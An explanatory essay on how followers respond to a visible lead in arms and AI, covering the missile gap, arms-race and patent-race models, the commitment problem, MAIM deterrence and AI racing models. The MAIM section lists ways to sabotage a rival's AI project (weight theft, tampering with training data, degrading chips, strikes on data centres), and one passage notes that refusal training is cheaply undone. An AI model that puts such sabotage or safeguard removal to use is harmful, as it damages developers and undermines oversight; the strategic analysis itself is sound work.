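# How rivals respond to a visible lead in arms and AI: matching, restraint or waiting

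## What counts as a visible gap, and what a rival can do about it

When states or firms compete in arms or technology, one sometimes shows that it can do something its rivals cannot. That side is the leader, and a rival that does not yet have the capability is a follower. Analysts measure the capability gap between them either in performance (how far a missile flies, how well a program writes code) or in the time the follower would need to catch up. Followers have copied leaders, built defences against them, bargained with them, ignored them and attacked them. Their choice depends on what they believe about the gap, and that belief can be badly wrong, as it was in the United States after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite.

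### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit, an aluminium sphere 22 inches across that weighed about 180 pounds. It circled the earth every 100 minutes, emitting a radio beep. Americans inferred that a rocket able to orbit a satellite could in principle carry a warhead to another continent, and the Soviet Union had had the atomic bomb since 1949. Accusations of an "intelligence failure" and a "missile gap" soon spread across the country, as Ryan and Keeley recount in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017).

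The United States had chosen a slower route to a satellite, though part of the alarm rested on the idea that it had been unable to launch one. In September 1954 Richard Bissell of the CIA had judged that the two countries were about equally able to orbit a small scientific satellite. In the autumn of 1955 President Eisenhower's administration picked the Navy's Vanguard rocket, two stages of which were still under development, over an Army proposal to launch a satellite a year earlier on the existing Redstone rocket. It wanted to keep a scientific satellite separate from the military missile programme. Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October 1957 that the pace of the satellite project did not reflect American progress in missiles, but neither the press nor the public believed him.

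The larger error was to infer a missile force from a working rocket. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers for intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961. It had four, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011). The rocket, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a reliable booster for spacecraft but a poor weapon. Its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each site needed enormous support facilities. Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few. Unaware of that decision, American analysts saw the tests continue and reasoned that a country that keeps testing a missile intends to deploy it.

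Analysts could interpret the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force either way. The CIA calculated that building a force of 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers, and it found no trace of such an effort. Air Force intelligence concluded that the spy planes had missed the sites. In 1960 the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200 (the number of launchers turned out to be 91). Parkinson and Potter remark that the dissents served the short-term interests of each service. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made accurate estimates harder by claiming in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. The agencies did not cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers until 1961, when they had satellite photographs and reports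 from a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the comparison was between the American missiles then planned and estimates of future Soviet ones. The "gap" was therefore a difference between two forecasts, but it still shaped American policy, including the missile build-up that followed.

### How a follower learns of a gap

A gap is visible once the follower knows about it, and how the follower finds out limits what it can conclude. A test shows at most that a device works. When the Soviet news agency announced a long-range missile flight in August 1957, the CIA's deputy director could only tell a congressional subcommittee that he neither confirmed nor denied it. Battlefield use shows more, because the weapon has to perform under real conditions. Germany had fired its V-2 missiles in the Second World War, and at the end of the war the Americans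 and the Soviets raced to capture German rocket scientists. Firms mostly reveal a lead by publishing results or releasing a product. Some other information leaks, as when the columnist Joseph Alsop printed the main finding of the reduced missile estimate of September 1961 four days after its date. Governments also spend heavily on agents, satellite photographs and other intelligence to find out what a leader would prefer to hide. Even a bare announcement, if true, shows the follower that the thing can be done.

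People on the same side may learn of a gap years apart. In December 1955, the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they estimated that it could do so that year. Eisenhower had read both estimates, so he expected something like Sputnik, but most of Congress had heard nothing. Ryan and Keeley attribute much of the difference between his calm and the public's panic to this advance warning.

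### Five responses

The most familiar response is matching, in which the follower acquires the same kind of capability through its own research or by theft. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb earlier than the Americans expected, partly because it had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

Countering means building something different that makes the leader's capability worth less. For example, a follower that fears a missile strike can protect its own missiles well enough that they would survive it. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s even hoped the Soviet Union would do this, because a rival that feels less exposed has less reason to act out of fear.

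A follower may also choose restraint and limit its own development, testing or use of a capability, either alone or by negotiating limits that bind the leader too. Under negotiated limits, each side needs a way to verify that the other keeps its word. Jervis argues that inspection helps most when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to do the same. Inspectors cannot rule out that a rival will turn aggressive later, but they can give warning. Splitting a large bargain into small steps also helps, because a side that is cheated at one step loses little and can stop.

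Followers are waiting when, for the time being, they neither match the leader nor bargain with it. Some lack the means to do either. Others can wait safely because no surprise attack could destroy them and they would have time to arm once the danger became plain. The American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb depended on whether the country could safely wait. Opponents thought its margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. They disagreed about how much a lead would be worth to the side that held it, which is often harder to estimate than the lead itself.

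The last option is preventive action, an attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from gaining or keeping a lead. A state may try it without expecting an easy victory. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army gave itself an even chance and its navy expected to lose half its forces. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) finds similar reasoning in Germany and Austria in 1914 and in Japan again in 1941. In each case leaders thought that delay would leave them worse off. They were worried about their overall position rather than one weapon, so these wars are loose parallels for a strike on a single programme. Still, they show that a forecast of decline can make a bad gamble look acceptable. Such forecasts can be far off, as the missile gap showed.

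Followers combine these responses and switch between them. Glaser (1992) mentions in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that a government may build a weapon partly to trade it away in arms talks. Eisenhower's satellite project, announced in July 1955, served both competition and inspection. He hoped that a scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries and so clear the way for reconnaissance satellites. That same month he proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower could photograph the other's territory from the air.

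### The security dilemma

A follower may arm against a leader even when neither wants to attack. Jervis explains this by the security dilemma: where no authority above states can enforce agreements, many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain correctly saw the growing German fleet as a weapon aimed at it. But the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, and the Germans knew it.

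Suppose two states must each choose whether to arm or hold back, and both like mutual restraint best. Each will still arm if it doubts the other, because the worst outcome is to hold back alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must all keep their posts to catch a stag but are tempted away by a passing rabbit. In the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other holds back, so if they meet only once, each arms even when it trusts the other. Repeated dealings make restraint easier to sustain, because a side that cheats puts future cooperation at risk. In both games, restraint fails mainly because each side fears being the only one to hold back. Anything that makes holding back alone less dangerous, such as a defensible border or weapons that would survive a first strike, gives a state time to see what its rival does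 before it reacts.

Leaders easily overlook how threatening their own arms look to rivals. A government with peaceful intentions assumes that its rivals know this, and concludes that anyone who objects must be planning aggression. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. Someone reasoning this way could not tell a frightened Soviet Union from an aggressive one.

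### What a show of strength does to a rival

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two ways a state can misjudge its rival, now usually called the spiral model and the deterrence model. The two models imply opposite policies. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, MIT OpenCourseWare notes for a course on American foreign policy, lays out the steps.

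In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another and expects better behaviour. The other is frightened or angry and becomes more hostile. The first state decides that it was too mild and applies more pressure, and a minor quarrel can end in war. In the deterrence model, the mistake is a concession. The state that receives it believes its threats have worked, so it makes new demands. When the conceding state finally stands firm, its rival no longer takes the warnings seriously and goes too far.

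Whether a leader should display a new capability depends largely on which model is right. If the spiral model is right, the display will push the follower to arm faster, so reassurance is safer. Under the deterrence model, the display will make the follower more careful, and holding back will invite a challenge. The course notes list conditions that favour each approach. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because it will take any concession as weakness. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when the thing conceded would help it take more. Misjudging a rival can be dangerous, as it was for Britain in the 1930s. Its leaders had concluded from the First World War that insecurity breeds war, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

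Glaser objects that the two models leave out an important kind of rival, one that is both insecure and greedy. The deterrence model assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, and understands that the defender is peaceful. It also assumes that concessions look weak and that backing down on one issue damages credibility on all the others. A real rival may fit only some of these assumptions. A show of strength could deter an insecure and greedy state from attacking this year but also make it more afraid, which could lead it to attack later.

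Not every arms race comes from a mistake. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, and treats those that arise from security competition separately. If each of two states feels safe only with the larger army, they will compete even if they understand each other's motives perfectly.

A follower's behaviour seldom shows which model applies. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and gives the example of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Khrushchev apparently sent them to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union. Later research suggests that he also wanted to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks offensive. But his reasons for caring about Berlin included keeping West Germany without nuclear weapons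 and propping up East Germany, which look defensive. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about such cases.

### Three dates

Dates are easier to establish than motives, and they can rule out some claims of provocation. The useful dates are when the gap became visible, when the follower's programme began, and when the follower fielded an equivalent. If the programme began before the gap became visible, the gap may have accelerated it but did not start it. If the programme began afterwards, the gap could have caused it, but proving that requires evidence of why the follower decided to start it. The response lag is the time from the first visible sign of the gap to the fielding of the follower's equivalent.

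The American satellite shows why the middle date matters. The National Security Council adopted a satellite policy in May 1955, and the White House announced the project that July. Sputnik flew in October 1957 and the first American satellites followed in early 1958, so the launch dates alone would wrongly suggest that the United States had copied a Soviet invention within months. The Soviet Union declared its own plan shortly after the American announcement, but it would also be wrong to infer that it was copying the Americans, since it had already set up a commission on interplanetary communication in late 1954.

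Choosing the dates takes some judgement because a programme can "begin" with a study, an approval or a budget, and these may be years apart. The research group RAND, for example, was writing about an American satellite in 1946. A follower may also act on a lead that it only expects. CIA officials pressed for an American satellite from 1954 because they foresaw the prestige that a Soviet one would bring, so rivalry helped to drive the project before there was a visible gap. To show that a visible gap accelerated a programme, one must compare the schedule or budget from before the gap became visible with what came after.

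### Why software may be different

A follower that sees a photograph of a missile still has to build one, whereas software can be copied for almost nothing. This includes a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone with the file can use to run it. A public release of weights therefore reveals a lead and hands over much of the capability at the same time, and a thief who takes the file gets the same capability. A follower may also train its own model to imitate the outputs of the leader's model, without ever holding the file (distillation). But a copy doesn't come with the computing power to run a large model for many users, the engineers who can build the next one, or the organisation that knows how to put it to use. A follower could thus match a leader's current model within days and remain far behind in the ability to produce its successor. Verification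 is also different, because satellite photographs eventually showed how many launchers the Soviet Union had but can't show how many copies of a file exist. They can still show the large data centres where developers train and run the biggest models.

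## Models of when a follower races, gives up or attacks

Even when dates show that a follower's programme began after a gap became visible, we can't tell from them what the follower would have done if the gap had been wider or harder to see. Researchers can vary these conditions in formal models. In the earliest model of an arms race, each side responds automatically to its rival's arms. Later models let the follower choose, and sometimes it does better to quit or attack than to race.

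### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who also worked on the mathematics of weather, first modelled an arms race in 1919. Let x and y be the armaments of two countries. They change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The terms ky and lx represent each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms αx and βy represent the burden of each country's own arms, which Richardson attributed to fatigue and expense. The constants g and h represent grievances, which are negative when a country is content with its rival. If both grievances are positive, two countries with no arms will start to build them.

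The race settles if αβ, the product of the two burdens, is greater than kl, the product of the two reactions. The first country's arms then approach (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl), and the second's approach (αh + lg)/(αβ − kl). If kl is greater than αβ and the grievances are positive, both countries arm without limit.

Suppose a leader starts with 100 units of arms and a follower with 20, and each has a burden of 0.4 a year and a grievance of 10. If each side's reaction is 0.2, the product of the burdens (αβ) is 0.16 and the product of the reactions (kl) is 0.04, so the race settles. If each reaction is 0.5, kl rises to 0.25, which exceeds αβ, and both sides' arms grow without limit.

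| Year | Settling: leader | Settling: follower | Runaway: leader | Runaway: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 69 | 45 | 102 | 89 |
| 5 | 56 | 52 | 164 | 163 |
| 10 | 51 | 51 | 335 | 335 |

The follower catches up in both cases. In the settling race, it starts by adding 22 units a year, while the leader cuts 26 because its burden is heavy and its rival is weak. In the runaway race, the follower catches up faster, and then both countries' arms grow together. With goodwill, represented by grievances of −10 on both sides, two countries with the same strong reactions disarm if their combined arms start below 200 and enter a runaway race only if they start above it.

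Governments also react late, because they take time to learn of a rival's arms and to build their own. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds such delays to the equations, along with a non-linear term for propaganda and psychological conflict. In Richardson's original linear model, a delay in reacting to the rival's arms slows the follower's response but cannot by itself make an arms race that would level off escalate without limit.

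The countries in Richardson's model make no choices, and none of them can win, give up or attack. A follower matches a lead because the equations make its arms grow with the leader's, so the model cannot explain why some followers don't. Neither side looks ahead, so the leader never holds back for fear of provoking the follower. Each side also reacts to the other's true stock of arms, whereas the Americans in 1960 were reacting to Soviet missiles that did not exist.

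### When a small lead ends the race

Economists who study patent races start from a contest in which two firms spend money on research and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Suppose one firm needs eight more months of work and the other needs nine. The follower could speed up, but the leader has less left to do and can afford to speed up too. If the follower expects the leader to do this whenever necessary, it should quit now rather than spend more money and lose. The leader can then slow down and finish more cheaply.

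In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole found that under some conditions even a tiny head start is enough to keep a rival out. Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985) reached a similar result for two firms that take turns moving towards a finishing line. When luck plays no part, a firm that is far enough ahead can be sure that its rival won't compete. In such a race a visible lead makes the follower give up, whereas in Richardson's equations it makes the follower arm faster. The leader wants the follower to see the gap, because a follower that doesn't know it is behind will keep spending.

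The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader before the leader can respond. Fudenberg and his co-authors described two ways this can happen. The leader may learn of the follower's extra effort only after a delay, or the research may have several stages, so that a lucky breakthrough puts the follower in front. The follower should then stay if its chance of winning times the prize exceeds the remaining cost. With a prize of 100 and a remaining cost of 15, it should stay if its chance is 20 per cent and leave if it is 10 per cent.

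Harris and Vickers added luck to their race model in 1987. In that version, the leader generally works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In a two-stage model by Grossman and Shapiro, competition is also most intense when the firms are close, according to the literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018).

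Many markets have no finishing line, and a firm that is behind goes on selling an older product. Philippe Aghion and several co-authors, including Harris and Vickers, modelled this competition as a ladder on which a follower must draw level with the leader before it can pass. Level firms try hardest, because moving one step ahead lets them escape a rival that is cutting into their profits. A follower tries less hard, because catching up only brings it into fierce competition with an equal. In a 2005 version of the model, stronger competition therefore led level firms to innovate more and followers to innovate less.

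The same gap can thus make a follower quit, continue slowly or speed up, depending on what second place is worth and how likely the follower is to overtake the leader. These models fit firms better than states. A firm that leaves a patent race loses its investment and can do something else, but a state that stops racing still has to deal with the leader. It may instead turn to countermeasures, bargaining or preventive action. An AI developer is in between, because it can sell a model slightly worse than the best one but may fear that the leader will eventually take the whole market.

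### A rival's success as news

In the models so far, firms know how hard the problem is. If they don't, they also learn from a rival's success that it can be solved. Jay Pil Choi modelled this existence proof in 1991 with a two-stage race in which nobody knows the rate at which firms succeed at the first stage. When one firm completes that stage, the other falls behind but learns that the stage is easier than it feared. According to Song and Zhao's summary, Choi found that an early success always benefits the rival.

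Song and Zhao's own model makes the learning easy to calculate. The first stage is either solvable, in which case each firm succeeds at a rate H, or impossible. Let p be the probability that both firms initially give to its being solvable. If each firm would announce a success at once and neither has done so by time t, that probability has fallen to

p·e^(−2Ht) / (p·e^(−2Ht) + 1 − p)

The 2 is there because a firm learns from its rival's failure as well as its own. If p is one half and a solvable stage takes a firm two years on average, each firm puts the chance that the stage is solvable at 27 per cent after one year without news and 12 per cent after two. If one firm then announces a success, the other's estimate jumps to 100 per cent.

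Whether the news makes the follower more eager to race depends on how pessimistic it was. In one example, the leader announces its success but keeps the method secret, and the second stage also takes two years on average. If neither side quits, the follower has a 50 per cent chance of solving the first stage before the leader solves the second, and then a 50 per cent chance of winning, so its overall chance is 25 per cent. A follower that had put the chance of a solution at 12 per cent had only about a 6 per cent chance of winning before the news, so it now has more reason to race even though it is a whole stage behind. One that had been 90 per cent sure of a solution sees its chance of winning fall from 45 to 25 per cent. With these numbers, the announcement encourages a follower that had put the chance of a solution below 50 per cent and discourages one that had put it higher.

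A leader that understands this may hide its success. Choi assumed that firms cannot do so, but Song and Zhao allow it. In their model, a firm that solves the first stage can announce it and collect a reward, but announcing gives its rival the solution, so both can start on the second stage. Firms that succeed early announce, because they gain little by waiting and the rival might soon claim half the reward. Firms that succeed later stay silent and hope that the rival, which has seen no progress by either firm, will give up. A follower therefore gets the existence proof only early in the race, when it is least discouraged.

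This pattern depends on the model's assumptions. Song and Zhao mention a model by Bobtcheff and co-authors in which a solution becomes more valuable with time, and firms hide their early results and publish mature ones. In Song and Zhao's own model, if the first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, one firm working alone is more likely to finish the project than two competitors, because the fear of being behind makes both competitors quit too soon.

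### Why a leader's promises may not be enough

A state that can neither catch up nor safely give up may consider attacking. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they do not agree on a division that both prefer to fighting. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become much stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later.

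Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each state 20, and the winner would take all the remaining income. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 480 from fighting, which is half the total income of 1,000, or 500, minus the cost of 20. An equal division would give each 500. Next year, however, the leader will have a new weapon that cuts the follower's chance of winning to 10 per cent. The follower could then expect only 70 from a war over the remaining 900, and the leader would have no reason to give it more than that. Even if the leader handed over all of the first year's income, the follower would end up with only 170. It therefore does better to attack now and expect 480, although both sides can see that an equal division is better than war.

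The problem is the size and speed of the shift. If the weapon cut the follower's chance only to 45 per cent, the follower could count on 385 in later years, and the leader could keep the peace by giving up 95 of the first year's 100. Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Even between states that know everything about each other, bargaining can break down when power shifts by more than the stronger side can compensate for in time.

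In this example the new weapon simply arrives, but a real government has to decide to build it, and its rival may be watching. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro include this decision in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If the rival is certain to see the programme and would attack it, starting the programme would bring only a war, so the state does not start and there is no war. The threat of attack is believable only if the weapon would leave the rival worse off than attacking would. Otherwise, the state builds the weapon and the rival accepts it.

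In Debs and Monteiro's model, war comes from poor observation. A state that has some chance of hiding a programme may try its luck, and a rival that cannot see clearly may attack on suspicion. Sometimes the suspicion is wrong. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was aimed at weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. There the attacker was already far ahead and wanted to keep its lead. The reasoning is the same when a follower attacks to stop a leader, except that the leader can usually hit back harder. (Statistics on attacks against nuclear programmes, discussed later, are a rough check on how often governments act this way.)

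### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, defined as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that tried to build it alone would threaten its rivals, because it might lose control of the system or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

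Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly drastic steps a rival could take. It begins by spying on the developers. It might next steal model weights, tamper with training data or make chips fail more often. Some of the tampering could pass for bad luck, because training runs are unpredictable anyway. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants come after that, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The leader could try to bury its data centres, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built.

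The scheme avoids the commitment problem because rivals don't have to trust the leader's promises about how it will use its strength. They rely on stopping it from gaining that strength. The scheme resembles the peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a state does not start a programme that its rival would see and attack. Timing matters more than in nuclear deterrence because sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds, whereas a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack if some of its weapons survive.

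Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" for the AI superpowers. Their historical evidence is thin. They mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three cases of actual sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied operations against Nazi Germany's. But Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and neither Iran nor North Korea could retaliate on the scale that China or the United States could.

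Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely China, as the follower, is to attack American AI and make the United States, as the leader, back down. Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack in ways that set American AI back by at least six months. If such an attack happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and they make each step more likely than not but put the chance of all three at about 25 per cent.

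Delaney doubts each step for different reasons. China might think that its nuclear weapons would protect it even from a superintelligent rival. It might also see no need to attack because it expects to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing the weights of the leader's model, though Delaney adds that it may lack the computing power to compete even with the same model. Unlike a nuclear strike, AI development also crosses no clear red line, because a developer can enlarge its data centres and training runs so gradually that no single increase seems worth a war. But Delaney notes that vague threats can deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and it is probably more careful as a result.

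MAIM also requires both sides to stay vulnerable. The American and Soviet governments limited their missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM might even want AI companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor their work and have milder options than missiles. But weak security also makes the model weights easier to steal, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep those away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

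*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, while a race speeds them up. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

### What rivals can see

A threat to sabotage a project in time is useful only if the state making it knows how far the project has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives several reasons why this would be hard to know. One is that spies and satellites can track chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms can advance a project with little change in any of these. The commentary's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than American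 developers did on comparable models. Senior American officials said they were surprised.

Progress might also be so fast that a rival sees the evidence too late to act. When the commentary appeared, at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone were developing advanced models, many of them at several sites. Watching them closely enough would require extensive espionage, and an agent who can report on a rival's progress can often steal the results too. The target might not be able to tell whether the agent was there to monitor or to steal.

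A false alarm or a missed breakthrough could be disastrous. The commentary imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, when China was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. They would be repeating the reasoning behind the missile gap, but this time it would lead to an attack. A state that missed a real breakthrough would be at its rival's mercy. If each side fears this more than it fears a needless attack, it has a reason to strike on weak evidence. Because each knows that the other has the same reason, it may decide to strike first.

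Hendrycks and colleagues expect some of this, and they want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it was complying, without revealing any secrets. That would help with data centres that both sides know about. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the arrangement can be stable only if states have both visibility and the ability to carry out sabotage. A follower that can't carry out sabotage has no threat to make, and without visibility it has to guess when to act. Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have modelled whether observation also helps AI rivals hold back without threats of force.

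### Demonstrating restraint

A leader could try to persuade its rivals that they have no need to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They consider the strategy plausible enough to weigh against others, but do not claim that it is the best. The United States would have to show that it would not threaten the survival of other countries even if AI gave it the power to do so. This restraint is narrower than a limit on development, because the leader may still build the system and gives up only one way of using it.

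The main obstacle is again the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest divide in two. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that even if the present American leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

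States often try to prove their intentions by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would not make. Patell and Guest model this as a simple game. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the follower does not. The leader sends a signal, and the follower decides whether to attack. If the follower does not attack, the leader gains overwhelming power and decides whether to exploit it.

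A leader's spending money up front does not help the follower tell whether that leader is restrained or aggressive. Both kinds of leader want to avoid being attacked, and the aggressive one wants this more because it has more to gain later. It will pay whatever the restrained leader pays, wait, and then take everything. A public promise is a little better, since breaking it would damage the leader's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a country with overwhelming power might not need anyone's good opinion.

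Patell and Guest are more hopeful about having the leader stake assets that it would lose if it broke its word. The United States could, for example, place a large number of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The stake would have to be large enough to matter to a country with powerful AI but small enough for American politicians to accept, and no such amount may exist. The United States might also be able to take the chips back by force. Another idea is to build weapons that physically cannot fire first, which would require sensors that neither side could fool.

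A leader could also make domination impossible by building AI that refuses to help with it. Developers do not yet know how to train models to refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of that training. Rivals would need to check the known systems and make sure there were no secret ones. An AI that refused to help overthrow a government might still help to build a successor that didn't refuse.

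These difficulties are worst when the follower is certain that it is about to be dominated. A real follower might doubt that AI can give any country such an advantage, that the United States will get there first, or that the United States would use the advantage. Suppose the follower considers domination five times as bad as a preventive war, and that such a war would certainly prevent it. The follower should then attack if it thinks domination is more than 20 per cent likely. If it puts the three probabilities at 50, 60 and 80 per cent, the chance of domination is 24 per cent and it attacks. If the United States can lower the last probability to 50 per cent, the chance falls to 15 per cent and the follower waits. So a measure could prevent a war even if it falls well short of proving that the United States will not use its advantage. A measure that works for only a few years could also prevent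 one if the follower expects to have caught up by then.

### Temporary and self-reinforcing leads

A follower's response depends on how long it expects the lead to last. It can wait out a lead that will fade, but if the lead will keep growing, each year of waiting makes its position worse. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models this difference for two economies that compete using artificial general intelligence. He assumes that the technology can replace human labour completely, works reliably and stays under control.

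Sytsma follows the gap itself instead of each side's total. In a simplified form of his model, with enough hardware and after the leader's initial advantages have worn off, let T be the gap in the quality of the technology and U the gap in how widely the two economies use it:

dT/dt = −aT + pU

dU/dt = −bU + qT

Here a and b are the rates at which the gaps close as knowledge spreads and the follower adopts the technology. The leader learns from wide use, which improves its technology at rate p, and better technology leads to wider use at rate q. When a and b are both positive, the lead fades if ab > pq and grows if ab < pq. This is the same as Richardson's stability condition, but in his model two rivals provoke each other, while here the leader's technology and its use of that technology strengthen each other.

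In one of Sytsma's scenarios, AI progress stalls. Both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year, so ab is 0.0625 while pq is only 0.005, and the lead disappears. In another, a and b are 0.2 but p and q are 0.9. Because pq (0.81) is larger than ab (0.04), the lead grows even though the follower keeps learning from the leader. If better AI also speeds up AI research directly, a can become negative, and the lead then compounds even without wider use.

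A shortage of chips or electricity limits how fast the leader can extend its lead, but it does not always save the follower. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn still more. Slow capital markets mainly delay the result.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values, and the gap eventually closed in only about 20 to 24 per cent of them. The ranges he drew from favour lasting leads, so this result should not be read as an 80 per cent chance of permanent dominance. He drew p and q from between 0 and 1, which makes their product 0.25 on average, while the highest possible value of ab in his ranges is about 0.11. In five-eighths of the draws, he would also expect better AI to speed up AI research enough for the technology gap to grow by itself. Sytsma chose wide ranges because nobody has good measurements of these feedbacks,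 and he does not present the results as a forecast.

The simulations are more informative about when a follower can still act. Sytsma took the cases in which the leader eventually became 100 times richer than the follower and let the follower intervene once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package restricted the leader's access to computing power and its ability to build more. It prevented the 100-fold gap within 20 years in 93 per cent of cases where AI did not speed up its own development, but in only about 12 per cent of cases where it did. Acting earlier raised the latter figure to only about a quarter. To carry out such a package, a follower would also need some control over the leader's supply of chips, so it would not be behind in everything.

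## Models of whether seeing a rival's progress helps restraint

A follower that cannot force a leader to stop may still hope that both will slow down. Researchers who have modelled such races disagree about whether this is easier when each can see what the other is doing. In some models, rivals who know each other's abilities take more risks than rivals who know nothing. In others, two competitors can hold back only because each would soon notice if the other did not.

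All of these models concern a technology that could cause a disaster for everyone, including the winner, and assume that rushing makes the disaster more likely. They differ in what the rivals see and whether they can still react to it. A competitor that learns its rival's ability before the race can work out how many precautions it must drop to win. One that can watch its rival during the race can also respond in kind when the rival holds back or speeds up.

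### Knowing how able a rival is

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

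A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three conditions. Either nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, or each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. It may seem odd that a team would not know its own capability, but they thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time. Organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. For two teams, the winner's safety level is as follows, with a maximum of 1:

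- μ/2e if nobody knows any capability
- x/(1 + e) if each team knows only its own capability, where x is the winner's
- Δ/e if everyone knows everything, where Δ is the gap between the two teams' capabilities

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the probability of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
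|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
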